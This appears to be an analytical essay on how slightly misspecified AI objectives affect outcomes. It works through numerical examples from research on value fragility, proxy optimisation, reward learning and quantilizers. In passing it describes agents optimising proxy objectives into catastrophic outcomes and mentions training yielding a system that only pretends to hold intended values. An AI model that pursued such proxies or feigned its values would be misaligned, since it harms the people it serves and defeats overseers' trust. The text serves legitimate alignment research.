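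*Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) shows that a person with quadratic utility and costly attention ranks combinations of unknowns by importance and may ignore the least important ones entirely. In the paper's simplest example, a consumer buys two goods without knowing exactly how much she likes either. Her tastes for them vary independently, each with variance 1. She can learn one thing before buying: her taste for one good, the difference between her two tastes, or their sum. A parameter θ measures how well one good substitutes for the other. When θ is 0.5, her expected loss compared with full knowledge is 1.33 if she learns nothing, 1.00 if she learns the sum, 0.67 if she learns about one good, and 0.33 if she learns the difference.

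The difference between her two tastes is most useful to learn because utility is flatter when one good replaces the other (curvature 0.5) than when she buys more of both (curvature 1.5). Her errors are in the objective, so she needs the most precision in flat directions, where these errors lose the most utility. If the errors were directly in the outcome, she would need the most precision in steep directions. When her two tastes have a correlation greater than θ, though, their sum varies so much more than their difference that she does better to learn the sum.

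## The argument applied to misspecified AI objectives

All of these tests require a welfare model that the planner trusts, and the designers of an AI system may not have one. They give the system an objective that they know to be an imperfect version of what people value, and the system optimises it. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether slightly wrong values would make the world slightly worse or ruin it.

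### The dispute over fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for ruin in a 2009 post, *Value is Fragile*. He argued that if a powerful AI optimises the world for a description of human values that is accurate except for one omission, the result will contain almost nothing that people value. In one of his examples, which Grace (2022) recounts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the description omits boredom, and the AI produces a future that repeats a single, otherwise perfect moment. According to Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate "most of the expected value of the Future".

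Grace replies that these examples set a component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She writes that the same reasoning would imply that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose does not look like a face. But a system that learns faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Such omissions are typical of a child drawing from memory, or of a person trying to write down human values. She expects an AI that learns values from a lot of data to make smaller mistakes.

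She also argues that human values form a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person's reflection could end in different places. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future it controls need not be worse for you than one other people control. Anyone predicting disaster therefore has to show how close an AI's values must be to ours to avoid it, and Grace says nobody knows.

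The answer also depends on how hard the AI optimises. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest sum of wellbeing and average utilitarianism for the highest average. An AI that can only make modest improvements to the lives of existing people would do much the same under either, but one that can choose how many people exist could create very different worlds depending on which it follows. The common example of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips is a poor illustration of slight errors because its goal has so little to do with human values. A closer example would be an AI that tries to be honest but has a slightly odd concept of honesty.

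*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short statement of a research problem, puts Grace's side in mathematical terms. If values resemble a convex loss function, a small change in the parameters changes the optimum's location and value only slightly. The paper also gives a counterexample in which putting a minus sign in front of the objective changes a single bit and leads to the worst possible optimised outcome. The two claims are compatible because the first measures change by distance in parameter space and the second measures it in bits. Reversing the sign of a parameter vector moves it by twice its own length.

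The argument from many small errors lies between these positions. It applies even when welfare is smooth and concave and the AI's objective gets every component nearly right, so it doesn't depend on omissions or reversed signs. Even so, the shift in the optimum may not be small. If curvature is at least m and each of the d components of the objective's gradient is off by ε where the AI stops, the outcome can be as far as ε√d/m from x*.

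This calculation assumes that the gradient is nearly right wherever the AI stops, but an objective can look close to W and still not meet that condition.

### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model Yudkowsky's kind of error. People value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot receives an objective that includes only some. If the robot settles on an outcome, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

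Their example is a website's recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure, out of the system's objective. If we assume that no attribute can fall below zero, we can compare this omission with smaller errors by gradually lowering the weight on diversity and well-being.

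| Weight on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.73 | 19.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 5.86 |

A weight that is 10 per cent too low causes a loss of 0.03, and an omission causes a loss about 200 times as large. This supports Grace's distinction. The omission moves the system to a distant optimum because two weights are wrong by 100 per cent, not because small errors accumulate.

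The omission still leaves 71 per cent of the utility, so Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a further assumption. A budget with 100 equally important lines, each of which always receives at least a millionth of the money, shows why. If welfare is the weighted sum of the logarithms of spending on each line, leaving one line out of the objective does as much harm as wasting 8 per cent of the budget. If the lines are useless without each other, the same omission does as much harm as wasting 99.99 per cent. Losing one component destroys nearly everything only when the others cannot make up for it, as with the O-rings of the space shuttle.

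Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm has no limit if moving far enough in any direction makes the outcome either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Then, for every level of utility, there is a floor for an omitted attribute low enough that optimisation ends below that level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the floor may not be that low. In his example, utility is x + y, neither quantity can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. An optimiser that maximises only x ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where utility is lower than at a starting point of (3, 3) but higher than at (2, 2). If the floor for y were −10, it would end with a utility of −5.7, worse than either starting point. Neth adds that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though optimising the wrong objective can still do harm when utility has one.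 He proposes a simpler condition, that reducing some omitted attribute to its minimum is always worse than the present state. If this holds, the optimiser eventually makes things worse.

### Every attribute with the wrong weight

An objective can also include everything people care about but weight it wrongly. Neth gives the example of someone who doesn't know the true weights of two features and just adds the features together.

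The recommendation example extends to this case. Suppose there are d equally important attributes, the sum of their squares is still limited, and the system's weights are 10 per cent too high for half the attributes and 10 per cent too low for the rest. The system loses 0.5 per cent of the achievable utility, whether there are four attributes or a million. The small displacements add up to a larger loss as d grows, but the achievable utility grows at the same rate.

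Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how bad such an objective can be. In their model, researchers train an agent until its objective passes some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. They call an objective catastrophic if this growing power drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, however the agent optimises. They also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends at or below some chosen level.

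In one version, the test is that the agent must prefer more of every attribute people value. This guarantees that the agent ends up on the frontier, where nobody can have more of one attribute without less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective that passes the test can lead to any point on the frontier, including the one people like least. A restaurant agent that values the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The test doesn't limit how wrong the agent's trade-offs can be, so this result is not about small errors. A complete catastrophe also requires an oddly shaped set of achievable outcomes, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

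If the frontier is straight, even a tiny error can make the agent's choice jump to a distant outcome. Suppose two attributes a and b can add up to at most 1, people value 1.01a + b, and the agent values a + 1.01b. People want all a and the agent chooses all b, at the opposite end of the frontier, but people lose only 0.01. The agent's objective is within 0.01 of theirs at every possible outcome, and an agent that maximises an objective within e of W everywhere can lose at most 2e. A jump to a distant optimum is therefore ruinous only if the objective is badly wrong at the outcome the agent chooses.

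### Rare disagreement and a thin spike

Cross and colleagues also study tests that count how often the agent's objective disagrees with human values. Their first example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. If the test allows disagreement on one setting in four, an agent can pass by being right about the other three while rating the crash as perfect. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single disagreement can still lead to catastrophe. If people regard no setting as perfect, only an exact match rules out catastrophe. If they regard k settings as perfect, a catastrophic objective generally has to be wrong about all k and at least one more.

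For continuous worlds, the test limits how often the two functions differ by more than a tolerance α on randomly sampled outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic objective can pass however small the tolerance and the permitted rate of disagreement. The proof adds a thin spike to the true function at its lowest point.

This can happen even if W is concave and exactly quadratic. Let x range from 0 to 1 and let W(x) = 1 − 4(x − ½)², which has its maximum of 1 at x = ½. Suppose the agent's objective is 0.999W, except that it rises steeply to 1 as x falls from 0.001 to 0. If we pick x at random, the chance that the two functions differ by more than 0.001 is less than one in a thousand. But the agent chooses x = 0, where its objective is highest and W is 0, its minimum.

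For this displacement of −½, the quadratic estimate gives the exact loss, 1, but the formula δ ≈ H⁻¹g fails to predict the displacement. The agent's objective has zero slope at x = ½, just as W does, so the formula gives a displacement of zero. The agent instead moves to a distant optimum that cannot be detected from derivatives at x*. The 2e limit does not rule out a large loss either, because the two functions differ by 1 at x = 0. A low rate of disagreement limits how much of the space contains large errors, but not the size of the errors or the displacement.

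Limiting how steeply the gap between the functions can change would rule out thin spikes, but this helps less as components are added. Suppose the gap changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If it reaches 0.25 at some outcome, it must exceed 0.05 everywhere within a distance of 0.2. With one component, this region covers 40 per cent of all outcomes if it is away from the ends, so a small random sample would find it, but with ten components it may cover only one outcome in four million.

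Cross and colleagues describe their spiked objective as "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. They prove only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that probability would require an assumption about which objectives training favours. They consider a preference for simple functions, but point out that the estimate would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity and could be almost anything.

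### Treating a means as an end

A more natural error arises when an objective rewards a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this error in an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to a goal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The agent's performance is its average reward per step.

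With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 999, or 9.79 per step. Suppose the agent's objective gives the intermediate state a reward of s instead of −1. Under that objective, staying there forever earns s per step and going round earns (1,000 + s)/102, so the two are equal when s is 9.90. As s rises past this value, the agent switches from repeatedly returning to the goal to staying in the intermediate state, and its true average reward per step falls from 9.79 to −1, the worst possible.

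The average reward is linear in the share of time the agent spends in each state, so welfare has no curvature and the best policy lies at a corner of the set of possible shares. A small change in the objective either leaves the agent at the same corner or makes it jump to a different one, with no accumulation of small displacements. The quadratic estimate does not apply here because it requires an interior optimum with positive curvature.

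Raising the intermediate reward from −1 to 9.9 is a change of 10.9, which is small compared with the goal's reward of 1,000 but larger than 9.79, the best average that any policy can achieve. An agent that stays in the intermediate state incurs this error at every step, and its true average is 10.8 lower than it could be. The result is therefore consistent with the limit for objectives that are close everywhere.

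Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for objectives that mix the true reward of a state with its value, meaning the reward people expect to follow from it. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent ends up at −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a share of 1.2 per cent is enough. They have proved this only for the three-state example. They expect the same problem in other environments where an agent can return often to a low-reward state that people value as a step towards high-reward states, but cannot return often to the high-reward states themselves.

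### Do learned objectives have shared errors?

An AI that learns its objective from data will make errors for several reasons. Grace lists the finite number of training examples and the possibility that training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values. If the examples are a fair sample, adding more should reduce the error from limited data, but the error from a system that pretends could be of any size.

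Marklund and colleagues identify a shared error that more data cannot remove. Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health. An assistant that sees this may conclude that they like the taste of vegetables. In a common method of learning from human choices, the assistant assumes that people compare only the rewards of the options in front of them. If people also consider what each option will lead to, then even with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns each state's value instead of its reward, up to a constant that affects no decision. Apart from that constant, the error at each state equals the value that people expect to follow it, so the method assigns too much reward to states that lead to something valuable, relative to states that lead to nothing.

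Such errors all follow from one mistaken assumption about how people choose, so they are far from independent. If welfare is sensitive to an excess of means over ends, the errors together push the outcome in a dangerous direction. Marklund and colleagues cite two experiments in which learned objectives showed the same tendency. In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, some of the learned rewards reflected anticipated reward, and in a 2018 study of Atari games, the learned rewards tended to favour steps along the way. But Marklund and colleagues derive the shared error from a model of human choice and do not measure its size, or the correlation between errors, in a trained system.

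These correlations would also determine how much engineers gain by training several models and comparing them. Neth mentions using a set of objectives and making sure that the system does well on all of them, but warns that they may all miss the same unmeasured feature. Averaging the models would reduce their independent errors but not an error they all share, just as research on separate budget lines does not correct an inflation forecast they all share. Engineers would learn nothing about the shared error from how closely the models agree.

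### The information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how precise a safe objective must be, measured in bits of information about human preferences. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the difficulty of picking out a single safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any given outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable, and so has to identify many.

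Rewards in this model range from −1 to 1. If performance must reach 0.5 to count as safe, and the corresponding benchmark for an agent that optimises an arbitrary objective is 0.001, the first factor is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. According to the paper, real systems would probably need vastly more. The paper gives the example of an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

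The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not between them. Smooth concave welfare, by contrast, changes little between nearby outcomes, and if it is exactly quadratic, the location of the maximum and the Hessian determine every loss. With 10,000 components that do not interact, this takes only 20,000 numbers. The theorem therefore describes agents that jump between unrelated outcomes, and it does not show that a smooth objective needs a prohibitive amount of information.

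### Optimising less

If an objective may be badly wrong in a few places, an agent that searches less thoroughly is less likely to find them. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one.

In the example with the spike, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of outcomes nearly always lands within 0.05 of x = ½. It hits the spike about once in 9,000 picks, and its average loss is 0.003, compared with 1 for the maximiser. Rare disagreement does protect such an agent, because if the objective is seriously wrong for a fraction β of outcomes, a random pick from the top fraction q is seriously wrong with probability at most β/q.

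But this protection leads to large losses when there are many components. Suppose there are 10,000 components, each with the same quadratic loss as in the example, and the agent's objective is perfect. A random outcome loses 0.333 per component on average, and a random pick from the top tenth loses 0.328. In so many dimensions, nearly all outcomes are about equally far from x*, so the top tenth is hardly better than the rest. A quantilizer can do well here only if it chooses among options that are already good, such as those a competent person might try.

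Engineers often restrict language models in a related way, by penalising them during later training for moving far from their original behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under a mild condition and for any limit on the information in the objective, some combination of objective and penalty strength makes the agent do better than one that knows nothing about its environment or human preferences. The result does not specify how strong the penalty should be.
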